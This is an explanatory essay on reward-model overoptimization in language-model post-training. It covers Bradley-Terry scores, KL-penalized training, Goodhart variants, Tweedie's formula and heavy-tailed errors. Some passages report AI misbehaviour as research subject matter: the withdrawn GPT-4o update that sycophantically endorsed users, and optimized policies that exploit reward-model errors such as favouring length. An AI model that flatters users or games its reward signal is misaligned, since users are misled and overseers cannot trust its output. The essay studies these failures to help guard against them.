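# Why gains in proxy reward model score should count for less at the high end

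## Reward models and the ways their scores are used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much a human judge would like the response. Developers of language models use these numbers in post-training, the stage that turns a network trained to continue text into an assistant that answers questions. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces back to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Reward models are useful because human review is expensive. A physician can judge a drafted clinical note, but a developer cannot pay a physician to read every draft a training run produces. Developers therefore optimize against a cheaper stand-in, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues,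 2026) describes as a learned reward model, a second language model acting as judge, or an automated benchmark.

Because a reward model's score is an imperfect proxy, a developer has to decide whether a rise from 6 to 7 should count for as much as a rise from 1 to 2. A developer who counts it for less is applying a concave utility function to the score.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers have mostly avoided asking annotators to grade responses. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) attributes this to worries about noise, calibration and the mental effort of grading.

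To turn the picks into numbers, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, recount. The model gives each response a score r and sets

P(y1 preferred to y0) = sigmoid(r1 - r0), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z)).

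Solving the formula for the score difference gives r1 - r0 = log(P / (1 - P)), so the difference is the log-odds that a judge picks y1 over the other response. y1 wins 50% of the time at a difference of 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2, 99% at about 4.6, and 99.9% at about 6.9.

Fitting the model is then ordinary logistic regression on score differences. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes the common method, which attaches a single-output layer to a language model and adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected), over the pairs. The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response is 2 points ahead, and 0.007 when it is 5 points ahead, so pairs with the chosen response already far ahead hardly change the weights.

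The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference, so a score of 7 means nothing without a zero point. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Researchers pick a zero point by convention. Some shift the scores so that the untrained model averages 0. Others use the score of a reference response to the same prompt as the zero.

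Reward models are also trained on very few comparisons per response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing language models, 130 models had shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, the items compared are individual responses, and each typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to estimate a separate strength for each response, so the network has to predict scores from features that many responses share. A score for a new response is always such a prediction.

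### Proxy score, true quality and error

A reward model's predictions can be wrong. Let U be the proxy score that the model gives a response, and let V be the response's true quality, judged by the standard the model's makers meant it to capture and expressed on the same scale as U. The error X is the difference, so U = V + X. A response with a proxy score of 5 and a true quality of 3 has an error of 2.

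Nobody observes V in ordinary use. Experimenters get around this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judge. The gold model labels the pairs, smaller proxy models are trained on those labels, and the experimenter can then measure both the gold and proxy scores of any response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used one with 70 billion.

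Overoptimization means raising the proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Aouad and colleagues use the word only for the fall, but the wider sense is more useful for judging what an extra point is worth, since a point that adds no quality matters too. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, stresses that an overoptimized model really has improved at getting high scores, on new prompts as well as old ones, and that the problem is what the scores measure.

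Lambert's example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later. OpenAI had trained it partly with a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the resulting model endorsed nearly anything a user said. The model did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it. Some expert testers had said it "felt off", but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

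### Choosing by score and training on score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If four drafts score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, but a developer can then fine-tune the model on the selected responses, a method called rejection sampling.

The alternative is to change the model's probabilities directly. Call the language model before any optimization against the reward model the base policy, and write π0(y) for the probability it gives to response y. Training then looks for new probabilities π that maximize

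(average score under π) - beta × KL(π, π0).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the base policy rarely produced. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by the coefficient beta. Aouad and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on the divergence, which is nearly equivalent because each limit corresponds to some value of beta.

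This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Fix a prompt and write u(y) for the score of response y. Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

u(y) - beta × (log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

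π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(u(y)/beta) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, training multiplies each base probability by exp(u/beta) and renormalizes. (Dandapanthula and colleagues use beta for the inverse of this quantity, so a large beta in their paper means strong optimization.) Real training runs only approximate the formula, but it is the standard idealization, and it shows exactly what a point of score buys. With beta equal to 1, each extra point multiplies a response's probability relative to its rivals by e, about 2.7, and it does so at the top of the scale just as at the bottom.

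The divergence also gives a rough way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n diverges from the base policy by log n - (n - 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for 64 draws and only about 10 for 60,000. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, therefore treats it as suited to small amounts of optimization and reinforcement learning as suited to larger ones. The comparison is rough because reinforcement learning diverges far more from the base policy than best-of-n does for the same gain, as Gao and colleagues found.

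### Concave utility

A developer can put any function f(u) of the score u into the training objective in place of the raw score, and f is then the utility. A utility is concave if its slope never increases, so an extra point never counts for more at a higher score than at a lower one.

Three shapes of f cover most of what follows. The first is a straight line, f(u) = u, which counts every point of score equally. It is the limiting case, concave only in the sense that its slope does not increase. The second is the cap, min(u, c), which matches the straight line up to the score c and is flat beyond that. The third is a smooth curve that starts steep and gradually levels off. A curve that bends upward, with increasing slope, is the opposite of these three.

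A small example shows the difference in training. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores 0, 2 and 4. The cap sits at 2, the smooth curve is 2 × (1 - exp(-u/2)), which levels off towards 2 as well, and beta is 1. The exponential formula then gives these probabilities:

| Response | Score | Base policy | Straight line | Cap at 2 | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
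| A | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 54.9% | 70.6% |
| B | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 40.6% | 25.0% |
| C | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 4.5% | 4.4% |

All three utilities shift probability away from A, but they treat C differently. The straight line multiplies C's probability relative to B's by 7.4, the smooth curve multiplies it by 1.6, and the cap leaves it at the base policy's ratio of one to nine. Changing beta would change how hard training pushes overall, but it would not remove this contrast, which comes from the shape of f. With a straight line, the steps from A to B and from B to C earn the same factor at any beta, whereas a curve that flattens gives the upper step a smaller factor.

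The shape also matters when scores are averaged. If one policy's responses always score 2 and another's score 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the two policies tie under the straight line. Under the cap, the steady policy averages 2 and the erratic one averages 1. Under the smooth curve, they average 1.26 and 0.86.

Changing the utility from u to f(u) preserves the order of the responses as long as f is increasing, so best-of-n picks the same winner with either. Sun and colleagues make it a principle of reward modelling that a score is good enough for finding the best response if it is correct up to an increasing transformation. A cap is a partial exception, because it makes every response above c tie, and best-of-n then needs a rule for breaking ties. Concavity therefore matters almost only for procedures that average scores or weight responses by them, and KL-penalized training does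 both.

When the utility is a curved function of the score, the choice of zero point affects the result, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt moves the responses to a steeper or flatter part of the curve. With a linear utility, Z absorbs the constant and nothing changes. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) address this by subtracting the score of a reference response before they apply any transformation.

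### What the comparisons leave open

Preference data determine how responses rank and, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the odds that judges pick one over another, but not how much one more point of reward model score is worth.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a chooser whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* presents this theorem as RLHF's justification for using a single numerical reward, but says that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF, because annotators' preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular. The theorem also fits RLHF poorly because it derives utilities from choices between gambles, such as a sure 2 against a coin toss between 0 and 4, whereas annotators compare two finished responses.

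The odds measure something closer to agreement among annotators. Sun and colleagues list the assumptions under which the formula describes annotators: each response has a definite value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a one-point improvement is one that 73% of annotators will notice and vote for, so a trivial improvement can earn many points if nobody disputes it.

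In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, removing an obvious spelling mistake wins close to 100% of comparisons, and so does replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements the same size. They prove that no algorithm working from such choices alone can always find the model that its developer would most prefer. As a remedy, they asked five annotators how much they would pay for each improvement, over some 25,000 pairs. A model trained on the answers predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Part of that advantage is built in, because the first model was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. The result shows only that the choices do not determine which way the utility should bend.

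The spacing of scores at the top of the scale depends partly on convention. Hamilton and colleagues note that a model that uses the normal curve instead of Bradley–Terry's logistic curve usually fits comparison data about equally well. If responses are measured by how often they beat a fixed reference, going from 99% to 99.9% is a slightly longer step than going from 50% to 90% on the Bradley–Terry scale (2.31 points against 2.20), but only 0.6 times as long on the normal scale. Anyone who trains on raw scores is therefore making an assumption, perhaps without noticing, about how much the last fraction of a percent is worth.

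Four separate but easily confused arguments support applying a concave function to the reward model score, so that gains count for less at the high end. The first is regression to the mean. When a response stands out for its high score, part of that score is probably error, so its true quality tends to be lower than the score suggests. The second is that reward models occasionally make large errors, so a score far beyond the usual range may be more likely to come from a gross mistake than from an extraordinary answer. The third treats the score as the odds that a response is acceptable, in which case further points add little once acceptance is nearly certain. The fourth is that many tasks only need a good enough response, and quality beyond that level is worth less even if the reward model measures it perfectly.

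## What a high score says about true quality when errors are ordinary

Suppose a reward model makes frequent, moderate errors that are unrelated to how good a response is. High scores then tend to be overestimates. Such errors are a reason to discount every point, but whether they are also a reason to discount points at the top of the scale more depends on how true quality varies among the responses.

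### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind this. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates them with examples from basketball.

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6'3".
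- **Extremal:** at extreme values of the proxy, the relationship that held among ordinary cases may fail. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** two things can go together without one producing the other, so changing the proxy may leave the goal where it was. Nobody grows taller by practising basketball.
- **Adversarial:** people with other goals learn what the proxy is and game it. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

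Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case as a proxy equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise, U = V + X. They call this effect unavoidable, because every inexact measure has some error. It is also the mildest of the four. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, someone who faces only regressional Goodhart should still pick the option with the highest proxy value, but should expect its true value to be lower than its proxy value. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the remedy as "just use Bayes!", which here means estimating the average quality of responses with a given score and acting on that estimate.

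### Why expected quality is the right utility

The expected-quality curve g(u) is the average true quality of the base policy's responses whose proxy score is u. A developer should use g as the utility function, provided that training changes a response's probability only according to its score.

To see why, suppose training multiplies each response's base probability by a weight w(u) that depends on the score u and nothing else. The exponential formula for KL-penalized training has this form, and so does best-of-n if it breaks ties at random. Two responses with the same score get the same weight, so their odds relative to each other stay as they were. Among responses that score 4, for example, the mix of good and bad is the same after training as before, and their average quality is still g(4). Averaging over all scores gives

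average of V under π = average of w(U) × V under π0 = average of w(U) × g(U) under π0 = average of g(U) under π.

The middle step works because w is constant among responses with the same score, so we can replace each V with the average V at that score.

Suppose 80% of base responses score 0 and have a true quality of 0. The other 20% score 2, but only half of them have a quality of 2 and the rest have a quality of 0, so g(2) = 1. If training raises the share of high-scoring responses from 20% to 50%, the average score rises from 0.4 to 1, while average quality rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A developer who knew only g could have predicted the average quality of 0.5 exactly.

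The developer wants to maximize average true quality minus beta times the divergence from the base policy. For any policy that reweights by score alone, that is the same as maximizing

(average of g(U) under π) - beta × KL(π, π0),

which is the usual training problem with g(u) in place of the raw score. The exponential formula therefore gives its solution:

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(g(u(y))/beta) / Z.

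The factor that multiplies π0(y) in π* depends on a response only through its score, so π* is one of the policies that reweight by score alone, and it is the best of them. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the factor also depends only on the score for another transformation of the reward.

An argument from reward model error therefore supports a concave utility only over the range of scores where g is concave.

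### Normal quality and normal error

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Since U = V + X and the two parts have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any given score on average, so g(u) = u/2.

A response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, so the score overestimates its quality by 1. A response that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so the score overestimates its quality by 3. Although the overestimate grows with the score, going from 5 to 6 raises expected quality by half a point, just as going from 0 to 1 does. The shape of the utility depends on the value of each additional point, which is constant here.

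Regression to the mean does call for shrinking the scores. Using u/2 as the utility multiplies base probabilities by exp(u/(2 × beta)), which is equivalent to using the raw score with beta doubled. With beta equal to 1, training on the raw score raises the average score from 0 to 2 and average true quality from 0 to 1, at a divergence of 1 nat. Quality minus penalty is then 1 - 1 = 0, the same as for the base policy. Training on u/2 raises the average score to 1 and true quality to 0.5, at a divergence of 0.25 nats, for a net gain of 0.25. A developer who tunes beta by checking true quality would find the same policy without considering regression to the mean.

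Flattening the utility would reduce the gain in quality in this case. With a cap at 0 and beta near zero, training keeps the above-average half of the responses in their base proportions and drops the rest. This uses 0.69 nats of divergence and raises average quality to 0.56, whereas a linear utility raises it to 0.83 with the same divergence. The cap does worse because it raises the probability of barely above-average responses by the same factor as the best ones, while the linear utility raises the probability of the best ones more.

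Gao and colleagues prove a more general version in an appendix, under the name Regressional Goodhart Identity. If V is normal and independent of X, then

g(u) = E[V] + (u - E[V] - E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) + ε,

where E stands for the mean and Var for the variance. The remainder ε is zero when X is normal. If X instead always lies within some small distance of its mean, whatever its distribution, ε is negligible next to Var(X) as that distance shrinks. The identity gives a slope of 1/2 for equal variances, and of 1/10 if the error variance is nine times the quality variance. In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, the effort of optimization divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances.

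"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" points out that if regressional Goodhart were the only kind involved, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. In the paper's experiments the gold score eventually fell, so either the errors violated the identity's assumptions or another mechanism was involved. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves responses away from the kind the reward model was trained on.

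Their fitted curves for the gold score combine a rising term, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, with a falling term that eventually outweighs it. They attribute regressional Goodhart to the rising term, which climbs more slowly than the proxy score. The normal example fits this reading, since true quality equals the square root of the divergence (1 at 1 nat, 0.5 at 0.25 nats) and the proxy score is twice that. The reading also implies that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons partway through should reduce the falling term but not the regressional loss, because the new model has ordinary errors of its own. When a commenter on leogao's post about the paper doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly, an author replied that only the part that satisfies the identity's assumptions separates neatly, and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

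### Tweedie's formula

Nothing guarantees that true quality is normal. Many prompts have a few excellent answers and a crowd of mediocre ones, or answers that are simply right or wrong. Tweedie's formula drops the assumption. It requires only that the error X be normal with mean zero and variance s², and independent of V:

g(u) = u + s² × (log f)'(u).

Here f is the density of scores under the base policy, and (log f)' is the slope of its logarithm. Where scores get rarer as u rises, the slope is negative and expected quality is below the score. The correction is larger where log f falls more steeply. In the normal example, log f(u) is -u²/4 plus a constant, so its slope is -u/2 and the formula gives u/2 again.

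We can prove the formula by differentiating the density f(u), which is an average, over all possible qualities v, of a normal curve centred on v. Differentiating the normal curve with respect to u multiplies it by (v - u)/s², so f'(u) equals f(u) × (g(u) - u)/s². Rearranging gives the formula.

Herbert Robbins published Tweedie's formula in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie, although Datta and Polson (2025), in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*, relay an argument that it should be named after Arthur Eddington. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) presents it as a way to correct the largest few of many estimates, which tend to be too large. When a developer chooses the top-scoring responses, their scores tend to be too high for the same reason.

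The formula is attractive because it doesn't require observing V. A developer can sample many responses, plot their scores and read off the slope of log f. But the developer also needs the error variance, which can't be determined from scores alone. For example, if scores are normal with a variance of 2, the error variance could be 0.2, 1 or 1.8, and an extra point of score would be worth 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 points of quality, respectively. Finding the error variance requires comparing scores with human judgements or a gold model.

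Differentiating the formula once more gives the value of an extra point:

g'(u) = 1 + s² × (log f)''(u) = Var(V | u) / s²,

where Var(V | u) is the variance of true quality among responses that score u. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, prove this along with a version for many dimensions. An extra point is worth a lot where responses with the same score still differ widely in quality. Where they are nearly all equally good, a higher score mostly reflects a bigger error.

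The slope g' is a variance divided by s², so it cannot be negative, and g never falls. When error is normal and independent of true quality, a higher score therefore never lowers expected true quality, whatever the distribution of quality. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) lists a case under normal error in which g falls, which would require (log f)'' to be less than -1/s². No density f of scores can meet that condition if the scores are true quality plus independent normal error of variance s², because g' would then be negative.

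When the error is normal, lowering beta therefore never reduces average true quality for policies that reweight by score alone. The decline that Aouad and colleagues call overoptimization needs another explanation, such as rare, very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a related result for light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger. With such errors, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true quality as the KL penalty loosens, assuming true quality has no upper limit.

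Dytso and colleagues also give the second derivative of g, which equals the third cumulant of V given u, divided by s⁴. The third cumulant is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and it is negative when a distribution's longer tail is on the low side. So g is concave at scores where most responses are a little better than the average for that score and a minority are much worse. In the normal example, quality at each score has a symmetric distribution, so g is a straight line.

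Datta and Polson show that, with normal error, log f is quadratic only if V is normal. For any other distribution of quality, g therefore bends somewhere.

Finding out where it bends is harder. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that Tweedie's formula is an identity only for score densities that some distribution of true quality could have produced. Datta and Polson prove that fitting log f with a polynomial of degree three or more, as one popular method does, gives a curve that no such distribution could have produced. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that any error in the estimated slope of log f causes an error s² times as large in g. There are few scores to fit near the top of the range, so g is least certain where a developer most wants to know its shape.

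### Quality with a ceiling

A limit on how good a response can be does bend the curve. Suppose an answer is either right, with V = +1, or wrong, with V = -1, and the base policy gives each equally often. Let the error be standard normal. The odds that an answer with score u is right are then exp(2u) to 1, and averaging +1 and -1 with those odds gives

g(u) = tanh(u),

the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent, which runs from -1 to +1. Dytso and colleagues use the same example. Expected quality is 0.76 at a score of 1, 0.96 at 2 and 0.995 at 3. By then the answer is almost certainly right, and the next point can add almost nothing. With beta equal to 1, training on the raw score makes a response that scores 3 gain 7.4 times as much probability as one that scores 1. Training on g gives it only 1.26 times as much.

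The curve is concave only above zero. Below zero it bends upward, because a very low score means that the answer is almost certainly wrong, and a slightly higher score hardly changes that. A ceiling can also produce a curve that is concave everywhere. Suppose a perfect response has V = 0 and flaws subtract from it, with larger shortfalls exponentially rarer and an average shortfall of 1. With standard normal error,

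g(u) = (u + 1) - h(u + 1),

where h(z) is the standard normal density at z divided by the probability of exceeding z. The table shows how much expected quality each extra point adds in the three examples.

| Step in score | Normal quality | Right or wrong | Perfect minus flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 to -1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| -1 to 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
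| 2 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

All three columns assume the same normal error, so the differences come only from how true quality varies. Any upper limit on V eventually has a similar effect. g cannot exceed that limit and never falls under normal error, so it must level off, though it may rise unevenly before then. If quality is equally likely to be -3, 0 or 3, g rises in steps, gaining only 0.55 as the score goes from 0 to 1 but 1.91 as it goes from 1 to 2.

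A noisier reward model does not necessarily justify a more concave curve. If the standard deviation of the error in the right-or-wrong example doubles to 2, the curve becomes tanh(u/4), and the steps from 0 to 3 add 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17. The first point adds much less than before, but the curve is nearly straight over this range because even a score of 3 leaves real doubt about whether the answer is right. The curve bends when scores are accurate enough to show that a response is close to the ceiling.

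### Differences between prompts and changes during training

The derivation holds for one prompt at a time, and g can differ widely between prompts. Suppose the error variance is 1 for every prompt, but the quality variance of the base policy's answers is 0.25 for a simple factual question and 4 for an essay. If quality and error are both normal, each extra point of score raises expected quality by 0.2 points on the question and 0.8 on the essay, so no single change to beta suits both. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* handles such differences by conditioning the density of scores on known features, which here would mean a separate density for each prompt or type of prompt. A developer who fits one curve to the pooled scores from all prompts may find a bend that no individual prompt has, or miss one that many have.

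Real training also does more than reweight responses by score. It adjusts a network's weights, so making one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely, including some with lower scores. Suppose that 90% of the responses scoring 3 are well argued, with a quality of 2, and 10% are padded, with a quality of 0. Then g(3) is 1.8. If padding is easier to learn than good argument, training might make the split even, and average quality at that score would drop to 1 with no change in the scores. Gao and colleagues describe a similar danger with length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

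Strong optimization can also push scores far beyond what the base policy produces. In the normal example with beta at 0.1, training on the correct utility, u/2, gives an average score of 10, about seven standard deviations above the base average. Fewer than one base response in a trillion scores that high, so a developer who assumes that g is still linear there has no samples to test that assumption.

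## Rare large errors and scores that are too good

If a reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 6 occurs about once in a billion responses. A learned reward model can make very large errors more often than that. It might score most answers with modest noise but give an absurdly high score to an answer in an odd format that no annotator saw. If such mistakes are rare but very large, they hardly affect ordinary scores, yet they can account for most of the highest ones.

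### One large cause or several moderate ones

A high score can come mainly from quality, mainly from error or from some of each, depending on how fast the probabilities of high quality and large error fall off.

Suppose that quality V and error X are independent standard normal variables, and we observe that their sum is 6. The standard normal density at z is proportional to exp(-z²/2), so the joint density is proportional to exp(-9) when quality and error are both 3, and to exp(-18) when quality is 0 and error is 6. The even split is about 8,100 times as likely.

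Now suppose that both parts have a density proportional to exp(-√|z|), which falls much more slowly, and that they add up to 100. An even split has a joint density proportional to exp(-14.1), and a split of 100 and 0 has one proportional to exp(-10), so the uneven split is 63 times as likely. A large sum of heavy-tailed parts usually has one large part. If only one part has a heavy tail, that part is usually the large one.

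Cunningham takes the names for the two patterns from a textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, who call the even split a "conspiracy" and the lopsided one a "catastrophe". If a random group of people has an unusually high average height, most of its members are probably tall, but if it has an unusually high average number of Twitter followers, one member probably has nearly all of them.

The same reasoning applies to A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. When the margin of error is one percentage point, Cunningham finds a measured effect of 2% very persuasive, but takes an effect of 50% as a sign that somebody misconfigured the experiment. If sampling noise were the only source of error, there would be reason to believe the 50%, because the noise is close to normal and real effects have fairly heavy tails. But implementation mistakes also cause errors,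 and these have a heavier tail than either the noise or the real effects. A reward model could likewise make gross mistakes with a heavy tail, in addition to its ordinary noise.

### A reward model with occasional gross errors

Let quality V be standard normal. Let the error X be standard normal for 95% of responses and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for the other 5%, regardless of quality.

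With an ordinary error, the score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and expected quality is u/2, as before. With a gross error, the score has a variance of 1 + 100 = 101, of which quality supplies only 1, so expected quality is u/101. The expected-quality curve averages the two:

g(u) = p(u) × u/2 + (1 - p(u)) × u/101,

where p(u) is the probability that a response scoring u has an ordinary error. Bayes' theorem gives p(u) from the density of each kind of score, multiplied by how common that kind is.

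At a score of 4, the ordinary kind contributes 0.95 × 0.00517 = 0.00491 and the gross kind 0.05 × 0.0367 = 0.00183. So p(4) = 0.00491 / 0.00674 = 0.73, and

g(4) = 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 0.04 = 1.47.

At a score of 6, the ordinary kind contributes only 0.95 × 0.0000348 = 0.000033, while the gross kind still contributes 0.05 × 0.0332 = 0.00166. So p(6) is about 0.02, and

g(6) = 0.0195 × 3 + 0.9805 × 0.059 = 0.12.

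| Score u | Chance of a gross error | Expected quality g(u) | Average quality of all responses scoring above u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.41 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 27% | 1.47 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Up to a score of about 2, the gross errors make almost no difference. The curve then bends, peaks at about 1.53 near a score of 3.6, and drops steeply. A response that scores 6 is worse on average than one that scores 1.

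The last column shows the results of accepting every response above a given threshold. Average quality is highest with a threshold of about 2, well below the score at which g peaks, because the accepted responses include all the higher-scoring ones too. With a threshold of 4, gross errors make up 89% of the accepted responses. Best-of-n has the same problem, since the highest-scoring of 64 drafts scores above 6 about 59% of the time.

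Strictly speaking, the error in this example is light-tailed, because the density of a mixture of two normal distributions eventually falls faster than any exponential. As a result, g reaches a minimum of about 0.07 near a score of 7 and then rises again by 0.01 per point, following u/101. If the error were truly heavy-tailed, g would return to the prior mean, which is the average quality of all the base policy's responses. For example, if X followed a Cauchy distribution, whose density falls off only as 1/x², g would be close to 2/u at high scores, which is 0.2 at a score of 10 and 0.02 at a score of 100.

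Gross errors also make training on the raw score inefficient. A divergence of 1 nat raised average quality from 0 to 1 when all the errors were ordinary, but raises it to only 0.21 once gross errors are added. The trained policy's average score is 6.5, because 30% of its responses now have gross errors, with scores that average about 21. A cap at 0.5 with beta near zero keeps the top 37% of responses in their base proportions, which also uses 1 nat, and reaches an average quality of 0.69. The raw score beat the cap when all the errors were ordinary, so making just 5% of them gross is enough to reverse the order.

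Tweedie's formula helps to locate the fall. The version for normal error doesn't apply here, but quality is normal, and the formula also works with the roles of quality and error exchanged:

g(u) = E[V] - Var(V) × (log f)'(u).

So g falls wherever the logarithm of the score density bends upward, as Cunningham observes. A developer could look for that bend in a plot of many scores, but the inference assumes that quality is normally distributed. A few exceptional answers can produce the same bend, and high scores should then count for more instead of less.

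### Outlier rejection in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians studied this problem long before reward models existed. In their terms, the distribution of V is a prior, the score is an observation, and g(u) is the posterior mean. Cunningham traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti's 1961 paper *The Bayesian Approach to the Rejection of Outliers*, which gave a simple example of someone who expects heavy-tailed noise and so discounts an extreme observation. The discount follows from Bayes' theorem, without a separate rule for discarding data. In 1973 Philip Dawid found conditions on the tails under which a single observation loses all its influence as it becomes more extreme. In 1979 Anthony O'Hagan distinguished error distributions that lead to such rejection from those, like the normal, that never do.

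O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review half a century of this work in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They explain that normal models settle a conflict between prior and observation by compromise, even when the compromise fits neither. The normal model in the earlier example with equal variances splits a score of 20 into a quality of 10 and an error of 10, although each is ten standard deviations from its mean. Heavy-tailed models typically favour one source of information and reject the other, wholly or partly, as the conflict grows more extreme.

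When a very high score conflicts with the prior, the posterior follows the prior if the error has the heavier tail and the score if quality does. If both tails are heavy, the posterior can have two peaks, one where the response is superb and one where the score is badly wrong. The posterior mean g(u) may then fall at a quality that hardly any response has.

These theorems cover fairly simple models. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the results "do not begin to address" models as complex as those in routine use. Work on extending them continues. For example, *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) gives a more accessible proof for regression. A reward model that scores free text is far more complicated than a regression, so the statistical results are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is.

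### Raising the average score at almost no cost

Outlier rejection concerns what a high score means under the base policy, while Kwa and colleagues study how heavy tails affect training with a KL penalty. They call a score distribution heavy-tailed if exp(a × t) × P(U > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a.

Their Theorem 1 says that from any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, one can reach an average as high as one likes at a divergence as small as one likes. To see how, pick a high score t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scale down everything else to make room. Those responses all score more than t, so together they contribute more than c to the average. The divergence is roughly

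(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(U > t)).

As t increases, the first factor shrinks like 1/t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero. With a light tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t or faster, so the product does not go to zero.

Suppose the original policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. If a new policy scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, up from one in a billion, its average score rises by more than 10 points. This requires a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.15 nats. The same gain requires 0.0003 nats if the new policy scores above a million in 0.001% of its responses. If the original scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising their average by 10 would require at least 50 nats.

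Such a policy barely changes average true quality, because nearly all its responses come from the base policy in their old proportions. Theorem 2 shows that if quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the base policy's average as the divergence goes to zero, whether or not error depends on quality. Theorem 3 extends the argument to language models. A model writes by appending one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A suitable choice of next-token probabilities can therefore reproduce any reweighting of finished texts.

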